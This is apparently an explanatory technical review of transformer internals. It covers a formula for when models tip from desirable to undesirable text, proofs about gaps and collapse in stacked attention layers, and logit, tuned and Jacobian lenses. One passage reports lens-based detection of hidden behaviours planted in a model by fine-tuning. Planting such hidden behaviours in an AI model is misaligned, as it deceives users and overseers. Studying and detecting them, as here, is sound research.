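Huo and Johnson ran GPT-2 in full, without its MLPs, and without both MLPs and normalisation, as a first check on whether the components missing from the simple model remove the effect. All three versions eventually switched to producing repetitive text, though the words differed. They note that the extra components can also change when the switch happens.

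This shows that a stack of attention layers can start repeating text without MLPs. It is weaker evidence about the formula, because removing components a model was trained with may itself cause repetition, and because the output switched to repeated text, which may or may not be undesirable apart from the repetition.

In May 2026 Johnson and Huo tested the formula's example in a full transformer block. They copied A, B and D into a 30-dimensional space, added ten heads, a skip connection, RMSNorm and an MLP, and generated outputs with 50 sets of random weights. Every run produced a D within 12 steps, and 40 of the 50 tipped at step 5. The average was step 5.1, compared with step 4 for attention alone.

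They also added the parts one at a time. The skip connection alone made the output tip earlier, at step 2, which matches the calculation above (one B, then D). Normalisation cancelled that effect. The MLP and the extra heads made only small differences.

The experiment's weights were only slightly random. The query, key and value matrices started as simple selectors that gave each head its own copy of the original vectors, and the output matrix started as the identity. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.009 was added to each entry in these matrices, and the MLP's weights were small too. The experiment therefore shows that a tip in the simple model survives small disturbances. A trained block can be very different from the identity, and its MLP can do much more than a weak random one. The main result also covers only one block, so it doesn't test what happens to a tip over dozens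 of layers.

### Predicting the timing in real models

In their broadest test, Johnson and Huo predicted only whether tipping would be immediate or delayed. They used three prompts, "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?", on seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. For each prompt they wrote six desirable and six undesirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat". They ran the phrases through each model and averaged each set's vectors in the second-to-last layer to get B and D. They then let the model generate one token, averaged the vectors of the prompt and that token, and applied the formula. The formula correctly classified the tipping as immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases.

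Johnson and Huo compared that score with a coin flip, which would do as well about once in 9,000 tries. But immediate tipping was far more common than delayed tipping, so a coin flip is too easy to beat. An earlier version of the test, in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), used six of the seven models and 18 cases. The formula got 16 right, compared with 13 for always predicting immediate tipping.

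A guesser with a 13-in-18 chance of being right on each case would get 16 or more out of 18 about 9% of the time. That calculation treats the cases as independent, but they share three prompts and the same phrases, and several of the models are closely related. The score of 19 out of 21 suggests that the formula got all three new Pythia-12B cases right. Always predicting immediate tipping would score between 13 and 16 on those 21 cases, depending on how Pythia-12B behaved.

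The definitions also make the test easier to pass. According to the February paper's methods, the formula predicts immediate tipping if the averaged vector, after one generated token, has at least as large a dot product with D as with B. The observed tip is the first step at which the averaged vector meets that same condition, so a prediction of immediate tipping cannot be wrong. Only cases where B leads at the first step test the formula. Five of the 18 cases were of this kind, and on this reading the formula got three of them right.

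As a check on the text itself, Claude, a language model, labelled each of 704 sentences generated by the six smaller models as B or D. In 16 of the 18 cases, these labels and the vectors agreed on whether D appeared. Both disagreements involved negation. The vector for "The Earth is not flat" is close to the one for "The Earth is flat", although the sentences have opposite meanings.

The agreement on the other 16 is less impressive because the labelling rules also counted off-topic and degenerate sentences as D. Small models often produce these when they always choose the top token. The negation failures also suggest that shared words strongly influence the vectors. "Is the Earth flat?" shares more words with "The Earth is flat" than with "The Earth is round", which could pull its average towards D whatever the model writes next.

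The choice of phrases adds uncertainty. When Johnson and Huo resampled the six phrases in each basin, many of the 95% intervals for individual cases included zero, so it was unclear which basin the prompt favoured in those cases. They relied instead on agreement between the six models, all of which leaned towards D on the flat-Earth and vaccine prompts. They also reported a score of 15 out of 16 after leaving out two cases near the boundary, which matches the 94% of "non-ambiguous" cases in the PNAS Nexus abstract.

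The formula gave wrong predictions when it used vectors from the first layer. It needed vectors from the second-to-last layer, which almost the whole network had helped to compute, and its single "effective" head stood in for the last layer. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that one real head early in the model had caused the tip and that later layers had amplified it.

Johnson and Huo also looked for the pattern in real conversations, using 207,443 chatbot turns from 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The share of earlier turns with undesirable content was the best predictor of whether the next turn would have it, with an odds ratio of 4.7, while the length of the conversation made no clear difference. The formula's extension to conversations predicts that the share would matter more than the length. But the analysis used labels on the text, and Johnson and Huo note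 that it does not test the vectors directly, so it cannot distinguish an effect of attention from any other process in which bad replies lead to more bad replies.

### Simplifications and independent evidence

The formula rests on strong assumptions. It uses identity matrices, which remove the difference between what a head reads and what it writes. It also assumes one head per layer, so heads cannot compete or cooperate. In the tests on real models, the researchers chose the phrases that defined good and bad. Johnson and Huo call the picture "extremely simplified" in their PNAS Nexus abstract and compare it to a paper plane.

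In *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, Johnson, Huo and Li (2026) replaced the group's earlier hand-picked direction with one learned from Llama-3.1-70B. They learned it by comparing the model's internal states in the most and least repetitive quarters of a set of training runs. On 140 new runs, the average position along that direction had a rank correlation of 0.93 with repetition. Much of this reflected temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, but the correlation was still 0.57 after they removed differences between temperatures.

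They also pushed the model's state along the direction while it generated text. At a temperature of 1, the strongest push raised the share of repeated four-word sequences by 0.26. This is better evidence than the timing test because it uses new runs and an intervention. But it concerns repetition, and it doesn't isolate any one head's contribution.

Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), who are outside the group, tested the underlying physics picture but not the formula for n* in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*. They ran GPT-2 on 20 prompts, each with a right and a wrong next word. For each of the model's 144 heads, they used the head's learned matrices to calculate how strongly its output should favour the right word, then compared the results with the full model's logit gap.

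The best match was head 5 in layer 3, with a correlation of about −0.70, meaning that it tended to favour the wrong word when the model as a whole favoured the right one. Bhattacharjee and Lee report a p-value below 0.001, but they chose this head from 144. Even if no head were related to the answer, the best of them would match this well roughly one time in ten.

A formula with identity matrices assumes that a head writes what it reads, which would give the wrong sign for this same head. On a prompt about the capital of Germany, what the head gathered by attention favoured "Berlin", but its output matrix reversed this, and the head contributed −0.195 to the gap.

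Bhattacharjee and Lee then removed heads on one prompt, "Lions are carnivores. Cows are", for which GPT-2 scored "omnivores" 0.85 logits above the correct answer, "herbivores". Removing a head that usually works against the right answer widened the gap slightly, to 0.88, instead of narrowing it. Removing a first-layer head, which they had chosen as a control because it correlated poorly with the answers, widened the gap to 1.72. They present their results as support for the physics picture, but they also conclude that the final decision is "a systemic property" of many heads.

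## Do differences grow or vanish in stacked attention layers?

Some proofs show that attention widens the differences between token positions at every layer, and others show that it erases them. The proofs leave out different parts of the transformer and measure differences in different ways.

### Gaps between positions and gaps between outputs

Let v be a direction in the residual stream. The activation at position i is s_i = v·x_i, which measures how far the stream at that position points along v. The gap between positions a and b is

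$$\Delta_{ab} = s_a - s_b$$

The logit gap compares two candidate outputs at a single position, so it can grow while the difference between positions stays the same. Suppose v is the direction from B to D, and two positions have activations of 2 and 1 along v. If later layers add 5 to both, D's raw lead over B grows by 5 at each position, but the positions still differ by 1.

A position gap can affect the output in two ways. If v points at least partly from B towards D and one of the positions is the last, a wider gap can increase D's lead there. If the positions come earlier in the text, a later head has to carry the difference to the last position, and it can pick out one position only if that position differs from the others.

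If all positions ended up with the same vector, they would all predict the same next token. In a decoder-only model the first position has access only to itself, so nothing after the first token could influence the prediction. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a network can do no better than give each token a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. The logit gap between A and B would then be the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, whatever the prompt. So a complete loss of position gaps would stop any head that responds to the prompt from changing the logit gap, but it would not bring the logit gap to zero.

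### How one head can widen a gap

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, studied heads that read and write the same direction v, which represents a concept such as "joy" or "animal". The head matches positions by their activations, with strength γ, and writes what it gathers back along v, with strength λ. If nothing else in the layer affects v, each activation changes to

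$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}}$$

A position with a higher activation gives more weight to other high activations, so the head adds more to it. Goldberg and colleagues proved that the gap between any two positions grows by the factor

$$\Delta_{ab}' = (1 + \lambda\gamma \bar V_{ab})\,\Delta_{ab}$$

Here V̄ is the variance of the activations, weighted by attention and averaged as the query's activation moves from s_b to s_a. The proof uses the fact that, under softmax, a slight rise in a query's activation raises its weighted average of the activations in proportion to their weighted variance. Since softmax gives every position some weight, the variance is positive unless all activations are equal. With λ and γ both positive, the factor is therefore always above 1.

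For example, take three positions with activations 2, 1 and 0, and let λ = γ = 0.5. All three can read one another.

- The first position has scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Its weighted average is 1.58, and the head adds half of that, so its activation becomes 2.79.
- The second has scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, a weighted average of 1.32 and a new activation of 1.66.
- The third has scores of 0 for every position, so it takes the plain average, 1, and its activation becomes 0.50.

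The two gaps of 1 have become 1.13 and 1.16.

In this model, later heads would amplify an earlier head's effect. Suppose an earlier head had raised the first position's activation from 1 to 2. Without that head, the first two positions would have received identical updates and stayed equal, so its direct effect of 1 on the gap between them becomes a total effect of 1.13. If v is the direction from B to D and the first position makes the prediction, the effect on D's lead before normalisation is larger, at 1.40. The lead is 2.79 with the earlier head and 1.38 without it.

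In this example, the upper gap grew less than the lower one. Goldberg and colleagues proved that gaps between high activations grow faster where the attention-weighted activations are positively skewed, meaning a few high values stand out from a mass of lower ones. Here the skew is negative because most of the attention falls on the highest activation. If eight positions rather than one have an activation of 0, the upper gap grows to 1.20 and the lower gap to 1.14. The theorem explains how an existing skew becomes stronger, but not how it arises.

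### Why the growth levels off

As the activations grow, softmax concentrates each positive position's attention on the highest activation. Each layer then adds nearly the same amount, λ times that activation, to all of these positions. The gaps between them almost stop growing while the activations keep increasing, so their relative differences shrink. Goldberg and colleagues call this equalisation. In the limit, each layer divides the relative difference between a position and the highest one by 1 + λ, which reduces it by one third when λ is 0.5.

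Applying the same head five times to the example gives activations of 13.53, 12.19 and 10.59. The difference between the highest and lowest has grown from 2 to 2.94, but the lowest is now 78% of the highest.

Other heads and the MLP also write along v. Goldberg and colleagues extended the theorem to cover these contributions when they stay within fixed bounds, and found that only sufficiently large gaps are then certain to grow. In the example, the first layer widens the upper gap by 0.13, so other components could cancel the growth by pushing the two positions together by the same amount. In simulations with an artificial head, such contributions slowed the growth and sometimes temporarily reversed it.

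### Evidence from trained models

Goldberg and colleagues looked for these heads in CLIP (which processes images), Qwen3-Embedding-4B (which turns text into vectors), and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. In each model, every concept they tested had at least one head that read and wrote the concept's direction more strongly than expected by chance. The median was six heads, and most were in early to middle layers.

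They then removed heads, starting with the ones best aligned with a concept. They measured the gap between the top 5% of positions by activation and those near the middle of the distribution, and compared the result with removing heads in 64 random orders. Removing the aligned heads first reduced the gap more in 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model. The three exceptions were closely related concepts in CLIP: appliances, electronics and televisions.

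This is good evidence that the heads widen the gap within their own layer. But the researchers measured the gap right after that layer's attention step, so the test doesn't show whether later layers enlarge the heads' contribution.

They also tracked how well activations separated a concept's tokens from unrelated ones. The share of a concept's tokens whose activations exceeded those of 98% of unrelated tokens rose through the early layers and levelled off in the middle layers. Even at its peak, this share averaged only about 0.4 on images labelled by material, and it was generally lower on text. The researchers had rescaled the vectors at each layer, so growth in the vectors' length is unlikely to explain the rise. The plateau fits the theory of equalisation, but it could also reflect the smaller number of aligned heads in later layers.

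### Rank collapse

The 1 in the growth factor comes from the skip connection. Without the skip connection, a layer would multiply the gap by only λγV̄, so the two gaps of 1 in the example would shrink to 0.13 and 0.16 in a single layer.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is Not All You Need* that in a stack of attention layers without skip connections or MLPs, the vectors at all positions converge on a single vector. Researchers call this rank collapse because a matrix with identical rows has rank 1.

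*Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) explains that the convergence is very fast because the exponent in the bound triples with each layer. A factor of 0.5 would become 0.5³ after one layer, 0.5⁹ after two and 0.5²⁷, less than a hundred-millionth, after three. The factor depends on the size of the model's weights, and the bound guarantees collapse only if the factor is below 1.

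Dong and colleagues concluded that skip connections and MLPs stop the collapse. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) shows more precisely that skip connections generally prevent exact collapse to rank 1. Positions can still become nearly identical, however.

Yu and Zhang (2023), in *Why "Classic" Transformers Are Shallow and How to Make Them Go Deep*, measure this with token similarity. They split each position's vector into the average over all positions and a remainder. The similarity is the average's share of the total squared length:

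$$t_{\text{sim}} = \frac{n\,\lVert \bar x \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i \rVert^2}$$

Here n is the number of positions and x̄ is their average vector. The similarity is 1 only if all positions are identical. Yu and Zhang note that it can reach 0.99 while the matrix still has full rank.

The three-position example shows how gaps and similarity can rise together:

| | Start | After 1 layer | After 5 layers | After 1 layer, no skip connection |
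|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 2, 1, 0 | 2.79, 1.66, 0.50 | 13.53, 12.19, 10.59 | 0.79, 0.66, 0.50 |
| Highest minus lowest | 2 | 2.29 | 2.94 | 0.29 |
| Lowest as a share of highest | 0% | 18% | 78% | 63% |
| Token similarity | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With the skip connection, every difference between positions grows, but what the positions have in common grows faster. So the same layers can satisfy the theorem that differences grow and still make tokens more alike, as a finding reports.

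Yu and Zhang found that in models with random weights, as before training, similarity rises despite skip connections. They built 100-layer versions of the language models BERT and ALBERT, and similarity climbed towards 1 in both. Averaging across positions preserves the part that all positions share and reduces their differences, so adding this average to the stream strengthens the shared part more than the differences, layer after layer.

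Those models are Post-Norm, meaning that they normalise the stream after every addition. Most current language models are Pre-Norm, which normalise only the copy that each component reads. Wang and colleagues calculated that, before training, similarity should rise more slowly per layer in deep Pre-Norm models. The stream in a Pre-Norm model lengthens with depth, so the relative size of the attention step (measured by squared length) falls roughly as one over the layer number, whereas in a Post-Norm model it stays the same at every layer.

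They also found that an untrained MLP reduces similarity by at most about 0.011 per layer, too little to offset the effect of attention in a Post-Norm model. In 48-layer models, subtracting the plain average of earlier positions from each head's attention suppressed the rise in similarity at initialisation, which supports their explanation.

*Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* reports that Wu and colleagues found collapse is slower when masking lets each position attend only to a few others. They also showed that attention with LayerNorm can settle at any rank from 1 to full. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) found a partial collapse in a trained model, GPT-2 Medium, where the vectors at many positions point the same way but others do not.

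### Clusters

Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet developed a more detailed account of how positions become alike. In their model, each token is a point on a sphere, because normalisation fixes the length of its vector, and depth is treated as time. Attention pulls the points together. Rigollet's overview of this work, *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025), describes how the points stay in several separate clusters for a long time before eventually merging into one.

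Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, worked out how the length of each stage scales with β, a number that multiplies the query-key scores and so makes attention sharper. The points first move into a small subspace, in a time that doesn't depend on β. Next, over a time proportional to β, they gather into clusters or spread out within the subspace, depending on the weights. If clusters form, they merge one pair at a time, over a time that grows exponentially with β.

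If β rises from 5 to 10, the middle stage takes twice as long, but the merging stage could take about 150 times as long if the constant in the exponent is 1. A model with a few dozen layers may therefore still have several clusters at the end.

Clustering can amplify or dilute a head's effect. When a head moves a position slightly, later layers enlarge the difference if the move puts the position in a different cluster, and erase it if the position would have joined the same cluster anyway.

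These results assume that every layer has the same weights, and they leave out MLPs. They also depend on how the value matrix relates to the query and key matrices. Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, combined the three into one matrix, A, for a model without normalisation. They proved that if A is symmetric and positive definite, distances between tokens never shrink, and if it is symmetric and negative definite, they never grow. (They measured distance in a way that depends on A.)

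For a head that works along one direction, the growth of differences depends on whether γ and λ have the same sign. Goldberg and colleagues assumed both are positive. If λ is negative, the head writes the opposite of what it reads, and with γ still positive, the growth factor falls below 1.

Pham and colleagues trained 24-layer models with weights constrained to satisfy these conditions. In models without normalisation or MLPs, the vectors shrank or grew with depth as the theory predicted. In a model with both, the positions in later layers still formed groups whose vectors moved in similar directions.

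### Several heads

Most of the clustering proofs cover one head per layer. In *Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Pendharkar (2026) extended part of the theory to several heads. Pendharkar defined an energy for each head that is high when positions match strongly under that head's scores, and proved that the heads' total energy never falls with depth if each head's score matrix is symmetric and equal to its value matrix. Real heads do not have to meet either condition, though the result still holds when the two matrices differ slightly.

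The energy of an individual head can fall even if the heads work in separate subspaces, because they share a normalisation step. Suppose a position's vector is (0.6, 0.8), and one head works on the first number and another on the second. If the second head adds 1 to its number, the vector becomes (0.6, 1.8). Rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.32, 0.95). The first number has fallen by almost half, although the second head wrote nothing to it. Rescaling could cancel the growth that Goldberg and colleagues' theorem predicts for one head's direction if other heads write enough elsewhere.

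Clustering can occur even when weights differ from layer to layer, as they do in trained models. *Homogenized Transformers* (Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet, 2026) proves this for many heads with new random weights at every layer. The strength of the clustering depends on the size of the vectors, the length of the text and the sharpness of attention.

Fedorov and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, made only the value matrices random and found that this prevents collapse to a single cluster. Two tokens can instead end up pointing in opposite directions. Opposite vectors lie on one line, so a matrix of them still has rank 1, but the gap between the positions is as large as it can be. Low rank therefore does not always mean that position gaps have vanished.

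Both studies describe models before training. Random MLP weights can also act as noise that keeps tokens from forming a single cluster, according to work discussed in *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026). The paper cautions that a trained MLP's weights are not random.

### MLPs and training

A trained MLP can push positions together as well as apart. *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* (Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus, 2026) compares the strength of an MLP's push with the largest push attention can produce. Attention averages the value vectors, so for points on a sphere, the length of its output is at most the norm of the value matrix, which is the most that matrix can stretch a vector. With several heads, the limit is the sum of their value matrices' norms.

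They proved that an MLP whose push exceeds this limit can gather almost all tokens around any chosen point, whatever the attention weights are. If the push always stays below the limit, then for some attention weights, no such MLP can do this. In deployed models, they found that some MLPs exceed the limit for some inputs, while MLPs in some later layers stay below it. The theorem shows what a specially designed MLP could do, so we can't tell from these measurements whether trained MLPs draw tokens together.

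In *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026) also accounted for training. Their model keeps the attention weights fixed and trains a simple MLP in each layer, with a penalty on large weights. They proved that in a deep model with the best possible MLP weights, tokens cluster in the early layers and stay clustered through the middle. Near the end, the MLPs can push them out of the cluster in whatever direction improves the output. Because of the penalty, the best weights let attention act unopposed for most of the depth and use the MLPs only where they affect the output most directly. A single training step is enough to produce this late escape.

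The assumptions are restrictive: training changes only the MLPs, every layer has the same symmetric attention matrix, and each token receives its own random noise. But the order of events resembles what Johnson and Huo saw in Pythia-12B, where tokens merged and later separated.

If trained models do work this way, late MLPs produce much of the final separation, so its size is a poor measure of how much an early head contributed. The early head can still matter, because an MLP gives identical vectors identical outputs. A late MLP may be able to enlarge a small difference between two positions, but no later MLP can separate them if attention has made them exactly the same.

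## How can the gap between two candidates be read at each layer?

A model computes logits only once, after its last layer. To read the gap between two candidates at earlier layers of a trained model, researchers use a lens, which translates the residual stream into token scores. The logit lens gives the gap the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. The tuned lens predicts the final gap from the stream at that layer, and the Jacobian lens estimates what later layers usually turn that stream into. When the candidates are kinds of text rather than single tokens, researchers can compare the stream with the average streams of two groups of examples. These methods measure different things, so they can give very different gaps at the same layer.

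### The logit lens

A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the stream at an earlier layer. For two candidate tokens A and B, let w be the direction in the stream that leads from B to A. The lens then reads the gap after layer l as

$$g_l = \frac{x_l \cdot w}{\sigma(x_l)}$$

The logit lens multiplies the length-adjusted gap by √d, which puts it in logits. The final stream is x_l plus everything that later components add. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the lens as setting all those additions to zero.

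In a 48-layer GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the top guess in early layers was sometimes nonsense and sometimes right only about the part of speech, but the guesses often came close to the final prediction long before the last layer. In one exception, a text repeated the words "when people say plasma", and the model's top guess for the repeated word became "plasma" only in the very last layers.

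A reading from layer 10 does not reliably predict the output. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite the top token, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

The lens also works only if middle layers store information in the directions that the unembedding reads. As nostalgebraist pointed out, one could build a model that does the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer, and the lens would produce only nonsense. Skip connections and the usual penalty on large weights discourage such rotations but don't rule them out. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding.

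A logit-lens gap can therefore grow just because the stream turns towards the output vocabulary. Suppose that at layer 10 the stream contains a vector of length 4 that distinguishes A from B, at an angle of 80 degrees to w. If w has length 1 and we ignore normalisation, the gap is 4 × cos 80°, or about 0.7. If later layers turn the vector to 60, 30 and finally 0 degrees without lengthening it, the gap becomes 2.0, 3.5 and 4.0. It has grown almost sixfold, although the signal is no stronger than it was at layer 10.

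A head that wrote this vector would still have a gain of almost 6. Its own vector contributes only 0.7 to the final gap, and the later layers supply the rest by rotating it. Gain therefore counts translation into the output vocabulary as amplification. This makes sense for measuring how much the head's effect on the output depends on later layers, but a high gain does not mean that those layers made the head's signal stronger.

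Belrose and colleagues found that the pattern of variation in Pythia-12B's residual stream differs more between layers that are further apart. They also found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token under the logit lens was often the input token rather than a plausible next token.

They also compared the average probability the lens gives each token with the average in the model's final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by 0.0068 bits. A bias this large may make the lens favour A over B at some layer whatever the prompt.

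Some of the bias can come from the final normalisation, which in GPT-2 includes a learned constant that adds a fixed amount to each token's logit. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, found that this amount had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. The constant therefore tends to favour the more common candidate at every layer, whatever the stream contains.

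### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for drift and bias. For each layer they trained a matrix M_l and a vector b_l, which translate the stream before the logit lens reads it:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x_l) = \text{LogitLens}(M_l\,x_l + b_l)$$

Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts only M_l and b_l to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it removed most of the logit lens's bias. The directions that influenced the tuned lens most also tended to influence the model's output.

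But a lens trained to match the model's output learns any signal that predicts it, including signals the model has not yet used to work out an answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For one question, the model had to identify Mars before it could give the answer, "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, while the other lenses also showed the intermediate step, "Mars".

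They found that in roughly the first third of the model, the trained matrix did almost nothing and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b_l alone. That vector is the same for every prompt, so an early tuned-lens gap may mostly reflect which candidate is more common. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that in early layers, frequent tokens dominate the tuned lens's top predictions but are a minority of the logit lens's.

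Growth in a tuned-lens gap is a particularly poor measure of amplification. Suppose every prompt in a set ends with a gap of either +4 or −4, and the stream at layer 10 does not yet contain enough information to predict which. The best possible lens would read a gap of about 0 there. Once the stream contains that information, the reading jumps to nearly +4 or −4. The jump shows when the outcome became predictable, and it can happen even if no layer enlarged anything an earlier layer had written.

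### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. In this case, it gives the change in each number of the final stream for a small change in each number of the stream at layer l. They averaged these tables over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,t'}}{\partial x_{l,t}}\right]$$

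Here t is the position where the change is made and t′ is any position from t onwards. The lens replaces all later layers with this one matrix, so the gap becomes

$$g^J_l = \frac{(J_l\,x_l)\cdot w}{\sigma(J_l\,x_l)}$$

If J_l is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. In the example with the turning vector, J_l would be the rotation that the remaining layers perform, and the J-lens would read 4.0 at every layer.

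The same matrix could give a rough estimate of how later layers change one head's contribution. If a is the head's output, a·w is its direct contribution before normalisation, and (J_l a)·w estimates its contribution once the effects of later layers are included. The ratio of the second to the first would be a kind of average gain.

However, J_l includes effects on later positions, which have no influence on the next token. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the public code sums these effects rather than averaging them, so the size of J_l depends partly on the length of the passages. Normalisation removes the overall scale from a lens reading, but not from a raw comparison between layers. Gurnee and colleagues also tested a version that counts only the effect at the same position, which would suit this purpose better.

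Averaging can also hide large effects. If later layers double a head's contribution in half of all contexts and reverse and double it in the other half, the average is zero. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the average Jacobian in four open models did not resemble the individual ones. They proved that the lens responds most strongly to directions in which small changes grow on the way to the output and have similar effects across positions and contexts. So it would be circular to choose a direction with the lens and then cite growth along it as evidence that depth amplifies signals in general.

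A Jacobian is exact only for tiny changes, and a head's output may not be tiny. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-8B the errors from this approximation grow with the distance to the last layer. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (Quemy, 2026) compared single streams with averages over many contexts in two small Pythia models. A matrix and a constant missed only about 3% of how a layer changes an average stream, but about 17% of how it changes individual streams. A lens that describes averages well may therefore be less accurate on any one prompt.

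### How reliable are the lenses?

Gurnee and colleagues tested all three lenses on six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found this concept most reliably in every set, by a small margin over the logit lens in two sets and a large margin in four. On multi-step questions, removing the concept's J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing its logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

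However, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, and the tuned lens was the best, as expected from its training. The J-lens gap between two possible next words at a middle layer may therefore not resemble the final gap.

The LessWrong post on GPT-2 reached a similar result and presented it as a failed replication. The J-lens ranked the model's eventual top token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers of the small model and 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. It also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, which is more surprising. The author is a self-described beginner and fitted the lens on at most 150 passages. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

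The same post shows how a lens can score well without reading anything useful. When the author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_l, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts, all generic filler such as commas.

In late layers, the choice between the logit lens and the J-lens may hardly matter. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used both to recover numbers that DeepSeek V3 computed while its text contained only filler dots. The logit lens recovered the three kinds of number in 78.7%, 57.8% and 88.5% of cases, and the J-lens in 77.5%, 59.8% and 88.1%. All the readings came from the last dozen or so layers.

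Petrowitsch and colleagues used the J-lens to look for hidden behaviours planted in Qwen3.5-4B by fine-tuning, with mixed results. They decoded the directions that fine-tuning had changed most and checked how high a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked. The J-lens usually improved the ranking within single layers, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers, so combining layers rarely helped. A refined version, the J++-lens, sorts streams into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and gives less weight to clusters with incoherent readings. It improved the ranking in all 12 of their settings.

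None of the lenses is very useful in early layers. In Sonnet 4.5, their top tokens almost never agreed in the first third of the model. The logit lens and the J-lens began to converge about 60% of the way through, and all three agreed in the last few layers. A gap measured in the first few layers is therefore weak evidence about which candidate the model favours.

### Projection onto the difference between two groups

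No single pair of tokens represents "harmful advice" and "safe advice". To compare such candidates, researchers collect examples of each, average the streams of each group at layer l, and measure where a new stream falls on the line between the averages. If μ_B and μ_D are the two averages and m is the point halfway between them, one such measure is

$$s_l = \frac{2\,(x_l - m)\cdot(\mu_D - \mu_B)}{\lVert \mu_D - \mu_B \rVert^2}$$

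This puts the average B example at −1 and the average D example at +1, the scale used in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025).

Johnson and Huo instead use the plain product of the stream with D − B, without subtracting the midpoint, which can change the sign. Suppose all streams lie on one line, with B's average at 3 and D's at 5. A stream at 3.2 is close to B, and s is −0.8. But the plain product is 3.2 × 2 = 6.4, which counts as favouring D. Even B's own average would count as favouring D, at 3 × 2 = 6. In the tipping model, the plain product is correct because the next output is whichever candidate has the larger dot product. A real model chooses between tokens, not averages of sentences, so a positive product does not show that it would produce D if it stopped at that layer.

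The projection measures how closely a stream resembles the D examples, and the resemblance may come from shared words or length. There is also no fixed conversion from s into logits. When Braun and colleagues added the difference between two groups to the stream of a Llama 2 model, the logit gap moved in the intended direction on average, but it moved the other way for about a third of samples.

The direction also depends on the examples and the prompt format. Braun and colleagues found that the same examples in different prompt formats gave directions with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Directions computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely from sample to sample, while those from 200 to 500 were almost identical. Johnson and Huo used six phrases per basin, which is very few by that standard, though they report that the averages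 were stable when they used more.

Some researchers adjust the direction for variation within each group. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) does this because prompts with the same label differ in length, wording and style, and finds that the adjusted direction separates harmful prompts from safe ones better. But the direction that separates two groups well isn't necessarily the one along which they differ most, because it may include some dimensions only to cancel noise in others. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) found that the directions learned by trained classifiers were far from the difference between group averages, and varied more when the training questions changed. The plain difference is probably better for tracking how far a stream has moved from one group towards the other, and the adjusted direction for deciding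 which group it belongs to.

Gurnee and colleagues used an adjusted difference to extend the J-lens to words of several tokens. For each of about 12,700 words, they averaged the stream at the end of passages written to lead up to that word, subtracted the average for other words, and corrected for ordinary variation. This would approximate the average derivative that the J-lens measures if streams had a Gaussian distribution, but real streams don't have one. The method also sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

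### A procedure for measuring the gap

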